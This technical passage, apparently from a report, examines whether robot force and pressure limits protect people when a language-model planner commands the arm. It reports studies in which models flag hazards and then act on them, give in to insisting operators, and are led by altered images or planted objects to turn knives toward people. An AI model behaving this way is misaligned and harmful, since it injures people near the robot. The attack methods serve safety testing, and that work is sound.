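A carried object can make that limit ineffective too. Suppose the boundary is 30 centimetres above the bench and the planner picks up a 40-centimetre rod. With the gripper at a height of 10 centimetres and the rod upright, the rod's end is at 50 centimetres, perhaps level with the eyes of a seated technician leaning forward. The controller, still set for the bare gripper, detects no violation. The integrator can lower the boundary by the length of the longest permitted object, or use a safety function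 that limits the tool's orientation to keep long objects horizontal. If the objects are kept horizontal, the side boundaries need to be moved inward by that same length.

### Long squeezes and repeated blows

The clamping limit of 140 newtons for a hand is the same whether the squeeze lasts one second or ten minutes. In the experiments reported in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, the plunger pressing on the volunteer sprang back as soon as the volunteer signalled pain, so nobody was held at the limit, and at least 45 seconds passed before the next squeeze. A pressure that is only uncomfortable at first can become painful after a few minutes, as in a tight shoe, and a long squeeze can also restrict the blood supply.

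A planner could cause such a squeeze without triggering any safety function. With the example threshold of 115 newtons, the arm can press a wrist against a fixture at 80 newtons for as long as the planner commands it to hold the part still. If the integrator cannot rule out clamping, DGUV wants it confined to the upper limbs, where the person is more likely to get free. The release switch is essential here. An integrator could also have the safety controller stop and relax the arm when a moderate force lasts longer than the task requires, although this is awkward if the job involves pressing parts together.

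There is just as little evidence on repeated blows. The Fraunhofer pendulum sped up with each blow until the volunteer felt pain, so a series on the forearm could have 25 blows at most. An arm moving back and forth across the example bench, at 2.3 seconds each way, could hit the same forearm about 780 times an hour. If every blow stays below the force threshold, the arm never stops, so the restart interlock never applies.

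Researchers could find out how many of these blows raise a bruise by repeating a painless blow for an hour and examining the tissue by MRI. An ethics committee would probably approve this more readily than a test meant to injure. Until then, ordinary software can count unexpected contacts and stop the robot after two or three. This would stop a robot whose planner is stuck in a loop, but an attacker who controls the computer could switch the counter off, so it would be better to put the counter in the safety controller.

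### Being pushed over or into something

The spring model ends when the tissue is most compressed, but the collision does not. From the equations that Zanella and colleagues derive, the share of the robot's kinetic energy that is still in motion at that moment is:

share of energy remaining = mR ÷ (mR + mH)

When the example robot hits a free chest with an effective mass of 40 kilograms, 27% of the kinetic energy remains after the force peaks. For an arm on a mobile base with an effective mass of 200 kilograms, 83% remains. The heavier robot may still meet the force limit for the chest at 0.31 metres per second, but after the peak it pushes the person along at about 0.26 metres per second, with almost 8 joules left.

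If the person's back then meets a machine and the motors keep the robot moving at that speed, the robot and the machine clamp the chest between them. The spring model gives a force of about 570 newtons for this second contact, twice the impact limit, so it is not acceptable even though the first contact was.

A slow push can be enough to topple someone. If a person weighs 75 kilograms and their weight acts 10 centimetres in front of their heels, a steady push on the chest at a height of 1.3 metres tips them backwards once it exceeds 75 × 9.81 × 0.10 ÷ 1.3, or about 57 newtons, unless they take a step. This is well below the chest's clamping limit of 140 newtons. Most people do step back, but a planner may have put a crate behind their feet. An adult who falls stiffly hits their head on the floor at roughly 7 metres per second, by the same calculation as for a falling humanoid. Under the spring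 model, the example robot's speed limit for contact with a free skull is 0.18 metres per second.

DGUV requires that the robot not knock the operator over, and recommends non-slip floors and suitable standing aids. An integrator can also use a light arm that stops soon after contact, and keep the space behind the worker clear for a distance greater than the arm's stopping distance. A space limit should keep the arm from reaching behind people, where they cannot brace themselves for a push.

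### The Moscow chess robot

On 19 July 2022, a chess-playing robot at the Moscow Open broke a seven-year-old boy's finger. According to McGourty's *Chess robot breaks boy's finger*, the robot had removed a piece from a square but had not yet put its own piece there when the boy reached in to recapture. The Irish Examiner's *'This is of course bad'* describes a video of the robot pinching his finger for several seconds. Four adults struggled to free him, according to the Associated Press's *Chess-playing robot breaks child’s finger at Moscow event* (2022), and he finished the tournament with his finger in a cast.

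Konstantin Kosteniuk had designed the system around an industrial robot. Assembly's *How to conduct a robot risk assessment* describes a tabletop arm with six joints and a two-finger gripper, playing three opponents at once. In an interview with MIRMI, the robotics institute of the Technical University of Munich, Robin Kirschner said that the arm was not tactile, unlike arms that sense contact and stop. None of these reports mentions a force limit, and the arm does not seem to have had an effective one, since four adults had to fight it. The accident therefore does not show that PFL failed.

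Universal Robots writes in *The recent chess robot incident should never have happened* that a force-limited arm would have stopped after contact, and that a risk assessment would have led to a soft gripper and sensors that allow movement only when nobody is near. The company sells force-limited arms, so it has an interest in the comparison. The advice about the gripper is the more important part, because when two gripper fingers squeeze something, their forces cancel out and the arm's joints register almost nothing. An arm can therefore stay within its force limit while its gripper crushes a person's finger. The gripper needs a separate limit, preferably a motor too weak to injure anyone and jaws that a person can pull open.

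The limits might not have protected this boy in any case. Kirschner and colleagues compare their pig-bone results with tests by Hohendorff and colleagues, in which a car window broke the fingers of adult cadavers. Most broke at 1,011 to 2,129 newtons, but one outlier broke at 291. That is barely above the 280 newtons the specification allows in an impact on an adult's hand, and a seven-year-old's fingers are much thinner. The pain studies tested no children, so nobody can say how much lower a child's limit should be.

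After a chess-playing robot broke a boy's finger, chess officials blamed him for moving too soon. Sergei Smagin of the Moscow Chess Federation said there were safety rules and the child had probably broken them (The Moscow Times, *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy's Finger*, 2022). A rule that people must wait their turn protects them poorly when they are concentrating on something else. It protects them even less when a language model plans the robot's movements, because a worker cannot learn the rhythm of a machine that moves differently each time.

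Smagin also said that this was the first incident in the robot's 15 years, but McGourty recounts an earlier near miss. In 2010, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik held out his hand to offer the robot a draw and had to snatch it away when the robot kept playing.

Power and force limiting (PFL) with the published limits is unsuitable as the only protection where children can reach the robot. In a factory, the same concern applies to visitors and to workers with unusually fragile bones or skin. DGUV advises keeping third persons out of the shared area and asks employers to consider the operator's state of health. The planner cannot take over either task because it cannot detect brittle bones from a camera image.

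### Accident records

Several studies have counted robot accidents, but none has separate figures for force-limited robots. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims. About 85% involved only medical costs and no more than seven days off work, and 58% resulted from contact with objects or equipment. Annual claims fell by 51% over the period.

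The study codes 75.7% of the claims as "collaborative", but integrators cannot use this figure to estimate how often PFL robots injure people. The reviewers based the code on the type of job, such as assembly, material handling or welding, using accounts of one to three sentences. They did not know whether the robot had a force limit. The claims also begin 15 years before ISO published its limits.

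Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, examined severe injuries reported to the US workplace safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. They found 54 accidents that involved stationary robots and 23 that involved mobile robots. The accidents with stationary robots mostly caused finger amputations or fractures to the head and torso, while those with mobile robots mostly caused leg and foot fractures. In Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, over 95% of them in manufacturing. Suresh and colleagues cite 41 robot-related deaths in the United States from 1992 to 2017.

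These records support giving priority to fingers and heads. They cannot provide an injury rate because they do not include the hours people spent near robots. They also leave out PFL's successes, since a worker who feels a bump and carries on files no claim. To test the limits, investigators would need to record the safety settings, the tool and object, the measured contact force, and whether a program or a planner commanded the motion.

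Even with good records, it would take years to learn much about planners. If 20 arms run for a year without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15 injuries per arm per year (3 ÷ 20) at 95% confidence, or about one per arm every seven years. That estimate also assumes that next year's commands will resemble this year's, but an attacker has no reason to send similar commands.

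## Tests with erratic and adversarial commands

In 2025 and 2026, several teams deliberately gave planners dangerous scenes and instructions, some of them using current models on real arms. Their results leave little doubt that planners issue harmful commands. But none of the teams measured how hard an arm under a safety-rated force limit hits a person or a measuring device, so the limits beneath the planner remain untested.

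### How well models recognise physical danger

A planner that understood physical danger would issue fewer harmful commands. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested this understanding by asking models questions, without moving a robot. The three strongest models of September 2025 chose the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average when given short written scenes based on American hospital injury reports. The best models scored 74% when they had to judge how an action would change the danger.

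Videos were harder for the models. They had to name the last moment at which a robot could still prevent the injury, and the most accurate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was off by 0.75 seconds on average. The example robot, crossing the bench at 0.45 metres per second, travels 34 centimetres in that time, so a judgement with that error cannot protect a hand.

Jindal and colleagues also gave the models a robot's physical limits, such as a payload of 10 kilograms per arm, and asked them to point to objects in a picture that fell within those limits. The models violated the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. An integrator therefore cannot rely on a prompt to keep loads within the safety controller's payload setting.

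Newer models still make many mistakes. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *EmbodiSafety* that Claude Opus 5.5 did best among their reference models, making fully correct safety decisions in 56.1% of 1,092 single-scene tasks and 61.5% of 540 longer ones. These tasks differ from the 2025 tasks, so the scores do not show whether models have improved.

### Harmful commands without an attacker

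A model that recognises a danger may act anyway. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six current models on eleven laboratory and household tasks, each with an innocent instruction and a hazard in the scene. In one task, a colleague asks for a buffer solution, but the two stock bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. The models chose the hazardous action in 14% of episodes when they answered in a chat, and carried it out in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm.

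Three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, account for the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2% to 80%, while the three closed models showed no measurable change. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before it acted. Some models also complied after a scripted operator insisted. Claude Fable 5.2 controlled the robot step by step in 220 episodes. It followed the original instruction in only 2 of them, but complied in another 54 after the operator insisted.

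In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested six models on real robot arms with five harmful instructions, most of which sound mundane. In text, these models had refused 72% of the requests. They refused in 18% of the 612 trials in which they set the gripper's position, and in 41% of the 252 in which they set the joint angles. One instruction, given with a doll on the table, told the robot to stab whatever was not the bread. The models refused it in 70 of 118 trials, often because they suspected the doll was a real infant.

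In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran 13 tasks once with each of five models on a Dobot arm. Without added safeguards, the number of runs in which a model caused harm ranged from 2 of 13 (GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon) to 10 of 13 (Grok 4.7). With so few runs, 2 in 13 is compatible with a true rate from 4 to 42%. The researchers also counted potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Four of the five models never completed the two tasks that involved moving a blade around a person's hand or handing a blade to a person, and often did not start them. Models may therefore be more careful near real people than tests with dolls suggest, but this caution would not protect a hand they fail to see.

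These studies mostly concern bad decisions, but force limits deal more directly with bad movements. Zhu and colleagues kept GPT-6 Luna out of the main physical tests because it had moved the arm unpredictably in preliminary ones and struck the table. Grok 4.7 also struck the table and hit the wrist camera. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that its researchers stopped testing GPT-6 Astra on real arms after repeated unsafe actions, some of which damaged hardware, though nobody was injured. In their remaining trials, the model seemed to understand the tasks more reliably than it carried them out safely.

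In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) added a filter to a VLA and raised the share of simulated runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. In the nearly 9% of runs that still included a collision, the severity of the contact would depend on the force limits.

### Attacks on learned controllers

*ANNIE* sorted violations of its safety definition, which is based on ISO/TS 15066, into three categories. It tested two small learned controllers, Baku and ACT, in nine simulated scenarios, three per category. The attack altered the images the controller received. The table gives the average success rate in each category, calculated from the results for the individual tasks.

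| Category | What counts as a violation | Baku | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A dangerous tool comes too close to a person | 83% | 60% |
| Dangerous | The arm or an object moves too fast, or the gripper lets go too soon | 60% | 43% |
| Risky | The robot touches an object it should not touch | 53% | 47% |

Averaged over both controllers, these figures are 72, 52 and 50%. The paper's introduction gives 52, 67 and 50%, which does not match its table. Each task had only 20 test sequences, so small differences mean little.

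None of the three categories corresponds to a force or pressure limit. The paper describes PFL, but derives the critical category from the safety-rated monitored stop and the dangerous one from speed and separation monitoring. The speed threshold comes closest, because integrators use speed limits to keep impacts within the biomechanical limits, but the paper does not derive its threshold from a permitted force. On a real robot, a monitored speed limit would also stop an arm that moved too fast, whatever images the attacker supplied.

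The researchers then tried the attack on a UR3, a small arm from Universal Robots, which used ACT as its controller to cut an apple. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm turned the knife towards a nearby person and approached. They had applied the attack to recorded sequences and replayed these on the arm, so the trials show that a real arm will follow such motions, but not how often an attack would succeed against a controller that responds to a live scene. In simulation, the attack's success rate fell from 50% to 10% when the attackers had no access to the controller's internals.

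An attacker may be able to cause unsafe behaviour by adding an object to the scene, without altering the images. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) left the instruction unchanged and used an automated search to place a hazardous object in the scene. Across six VLAs, the average rate of unsafe behaviour ranged from 64.9 to 95.5%. Within each of the three model families, the version that was better at ordinary tasks was also easier to lead into unsafe behaviour. Scenes refined on one model generally worked better on others too. On real Franka arms, more than 80% of trials ended with the robot grasping a knife or knocking over cups.

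### What the tests recorded

The next table covers the studies in which a model controlled an arm.

| Study | Source of the harmful command | Arm | Safety-rated force limit | Contact force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt | Model's decision in a hazardous scene | Simulated | Not reported | Not measured |
| Sun and colleagues | Harmful instruction | Simulated and real | Not reported | Not measured |
| Zhu and colleagues | Model error, harmful instruction or planted text | Simulated and real | Not reported | Not measured |
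| *An Unexpected Robot Policy* | Model error | Simulated and real | Not reported | Not measured |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Model error | Simulated and real | Not reported | Collisions counted |
| *ANNIE* | Altered images | Simulated and real | Not reported | Not measured |
| Zhang and colleagues | Altered scene | Simulated and real | Not reported | Simulated contacts with furniture, some above 100 N |

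A harmful command causes a contact injury only if the arm carries it out, reaches a person and hits or squeezes them hard enough, so the rate of harmful commands is not the rate of injury. Alt's 47% includes no such contact, because the hazards in that study are things like toxic gas, fire and spilled bacteria. PFL would not prevent these hazards, since pouring bleach into acid takes almost no force.

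The tests on real arms provide little more evidence about the limits. Some of the arms may have had their force limits switched on, but without a record of the settings nobody can tell whether the limits worked, failed or were never triggered. The damaged hardware doesn't establish whether the force would have injured a person, because a camera mount may break under a force that a hand would tolerate. A simulated arm without safety functions shows what a planner would command, but not how an arm with limits would respond.

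Better simulation could narrow the gap. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) notes that existing systems do not combine calibrated contact forces, physics-based scoring and a soft body that moves when pushed. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) states that predicting the load from a particular robot requires a model of its mechanics, its controller and the contact as it develops. Measuring the force is simpler than predicting it when the arm is already set up on a bench.

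### What errors and attacks demand of the limits

An attacker can search for the worst contact that a robot can make, which an error would produce only by chance. In *ANNIE*, disturbances that pushed the arm in random directions caused a violation in 10% of cases. The rate rose to 30% when they pushed the arm in a fixed direction towards the person, and to 50% when the direction was adjusted as the scene changed.

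The same difference applies to force. On the UR10e, random errors would cause collisions across the whole range of forces that Svarny and colleagues mapped, while an attacker who knew the map would aim for collisions near the base, where the arm hits hardest.

Suppose a share q of the reachable contacts exceeds a biomechanical limit. If errors pick contacts at random, the chance that n of them include at least one above the limit is:

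1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is one in a thousand, a test of 100 contacts has only a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 contacts.

If errors were the only concern, an integrator might accept a rare and slight excess over a limit, much as the standard accepts a small failure rate for a safety function. The integrator would need some confidence that errors are rare and scattered, which they may not be, because twenty arms that run the same model can all misread the same transparent housing in the same way. Against an attacker, frequency is irrelevant, because a single reachable contact above the limit defeats the bound. An attacker can also try to change the settings, or do harm within the limits with a sharp object or repeated blows.

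If the limits bound the worst contact the robot can make, the same settings protect against both errors and attacks. Thousands of hours of ordinary work could show that errors rarely cause excessive force, but only a search for the worst contact can provide much evidence about attacks.

### Automated search for hazardous contacts

Engineers had a method for such a search before language models controlled robots. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) placed a simulated person in a robot cell and let an algorithm choose the person's movements. They counted a state as unsafe if the person touched the robot while it was moving fast enough to exceed the ISO/TS 15066 force limit for the body part in contact.

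At each step, the person could combine one of six walking movements with one of six postures. This allows 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, sequences of eight steps, far too many to try them all. The algorithm gave higher scores to sequences that brought the person close to a dangerous contact, and tried more variations of those. It also checked whether the person's arm could reach the robot around or behind a barrier.

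Huck and colleagues built six workplaces, each with one deliberate safety flaw, and ran the search ten times per workplace, with at most 320 sequences per run. The guided search missed the flaw in 1 of the 60 runs, and a random search missed it in 7. The random search did fairly well, presumably because the planted flaws were not very hard to find. Guided search should have a larger advantage when dangerous contacts are rarer.

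The study searched over what a person might do near a robot with fixed behaviour, but a test of planners has to search over the robot's commands. It also estimated the force with ISO's formula, ignoring the robot's direction of motion, so it flagged some harmless contacts. The search could also pass contacts that are too hard, because Kirschner and colleagues later measured forces on a clamped hand well above what the same formula predicts. Measuring each contact on a real robot arm would avoid both errors.

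### A decisive test

A decisive test would run a real arm with its production safety settings against a measuring device instead of a person, and search for the commands that produce the highest force and pressure. Nobody would be within the arm's reach.

The bound is supposed to hold for any command, so the tester does not have to attack a language model. The search program can send motion requests through the same connection the planner uses. This covers both a confused planner and a hijacked one, and the result stays valid when the supplier updates the model, provided the connection and the safety settings stay the same. In a separate run, a real planner should do ordinary work with the device on the bench, to check whether it can cause any kind of contact that the search left out.

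For each contact, the search program may choose the arm's starting posture, path and requested speed, the part of the arm that hits the measuring device, and the object in the gripper, which can be anything the arm could pick up in that workplace. It may also repeat a motion after a stop, if the planner could. After each contact, it uses the measured force and pressure to search for a command that raises them. Pressure-sensitive film is impractical because someone would have to replace it after every contact, so the device needs an electronic pressure sensor. The tester also has to turn the device between batches so that it faces the approaching arm.

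On the example bench, the tester could place a device with the hand's spring at nine positions, mostly near the robot's base, where the forces are likely to be highest. If each position takes half an hour to set up and each contact takes 30 seconds, a search with 120 contacts per position would take about 13.5 hours. Of the 1,080 contacts, 360 could be random, to represent errors, and the rest could be guided.

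Existing laboratories could run these tests. Sun and colleagues ran 864 trials on a real two-armed robot. *Inspect Robots* (2026), which presents software for testing language models on robots, reports that its researchers took less than two days per benchmark to set up two benchmarks and run a first model on each. Laboratories would still need to add the measuring device and the search.

A search program may find nothing because it searches poorly, so the tester should plant flaws, as Huck and colleagues did, and check that the program finds them. These could include a payload setting that is wrong by 5 kilograms and a missing position limit near the base. The flaws must be mild enough not to destroy the device.

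The next table gives possible criteria for a clamped hand, based on the published limits for the back of the hand and allowing for a 10% error in the device.

| Reading | Supports the bound if every reading is at most | Refutes it if a reading exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force | 252 N | 308 N |
| Force after half a second | 126 N | 154 N |
| Peak pressure | 342 N/cm² | 418 N/cm² |
| Pressure after half a second | 171 N/cm² | 209 N/cm² |

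One reading above the right-hand column refutes the bound for that installation if the tester can reproduce it, the safety settings have not changed and no component has failed. The command that produced the reading also indicates the cause, such as a slow stop, a wrong payload or an unmonitored elbow. The integrator can then lower a limit and repeat the search. If the search keeps finding excessive contacts until the arm is too slow to be useful, PFL cannot protect people from an open-ended planner on that bench. Readings between the two columns are inconclusive and require a more accurate device or lower settings.

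These tests can support the bound only provisionally. If none of the 360 random contacts exceeds a limit, the true share of contacts that exceed a limit is below about 0.8% at 95% confidence, assuming that real errors resemble the random commands. The guided search provides no similar figure, and its results are only as convincing as its record of finding flaws planted to test it.

The force may well stay within its limit while the pressure exceeds its limit, because the safety functions cannot detect the shape of what the gripper holds. The tester should therefore run the search twice, once with only approved objects and once with anything the arm could pick up. If only the first run passes, the bound depends on keeping other objects out of the arm's reach.
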